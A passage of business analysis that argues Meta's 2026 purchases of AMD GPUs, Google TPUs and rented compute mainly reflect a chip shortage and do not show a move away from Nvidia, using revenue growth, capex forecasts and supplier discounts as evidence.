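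In a shortage, every supplier's sales should rise, and buyers should value early delivery over a low price. That is close to what happened in 2026. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue rose by 71 per cent, while AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled and Google began selling TPUs outright. If Meta and its competitors had been replacing Nvidia with other chips, some of AMD's and Google's growth should have come at Nvidia's expense. Meta also rented computing on long contracts that probably cost more than owning the same equipment, which makes sense mainly for a company that needs capacity quickly.

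The forecasts for 2027 are consistent with this. Nvidia expects to grow by about 75 per cent, while a forecast it cites shows capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers rising by about 63 per cent, from $800 billion to $1.3 trillion. Nvidia's figure includes its other customers, so it could still lose some of the hyperscalers' spending. But it clearly doesn't expect the new TPU, AMD and MTIA capacity to leave it with unsold GPUs.

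Buyers in February may have been short of chips they trusted to work at scale, and seen the alternatives as riskier. AMD hadn't yet delivered a Helios rack when Meta signed, and TPUs still required extra software work. That would explain why AMD gave shares to Meta as a discount on its GPUs, and why Nowak forecast a margin of only 30 per cent on TPUs. If accelerators of every kind had been severely scarce, AMD could have sold its GPUs without giving up shares, and TPUs should have earned a higher margin. If this explanation is right, the shortage strengthens Nvidia's hold, because customers will pay its full price to avoid the risk and accept another company's chips only at a discount.

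A shortage alone doesn't explain Meta's longest projects either. Meta began designing accelerators in 2020, extended its agreement with Broadcom to 2029 and chose a Qualcomm CPU that won't enter production until late 2028. None of these projects could supply much computing in time to relieve the shortage Meta faced when it signed with Nvidia. The shortage best explains the size and speed of Meta's orders in 2026, but Meta would probably have wanted several suppliers even without it.

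Once chips are plentiful, a company that bought from many suppliers only because of a shortage should return to the one or two it prefers, because each additional kind of chip needs its own software, spare parts and engineers. Meta can drop most of its alternatives to Nvidia fairly cheaply, since it has committed to buy only the first gigawatt from AMD and its rentals will expire. If it still buys from AMD and builds MTIA in 2028 and 2029, when it could get all the Nvidia GPUs it wanted, it will be because those chips are useful for more than covering a shortage.
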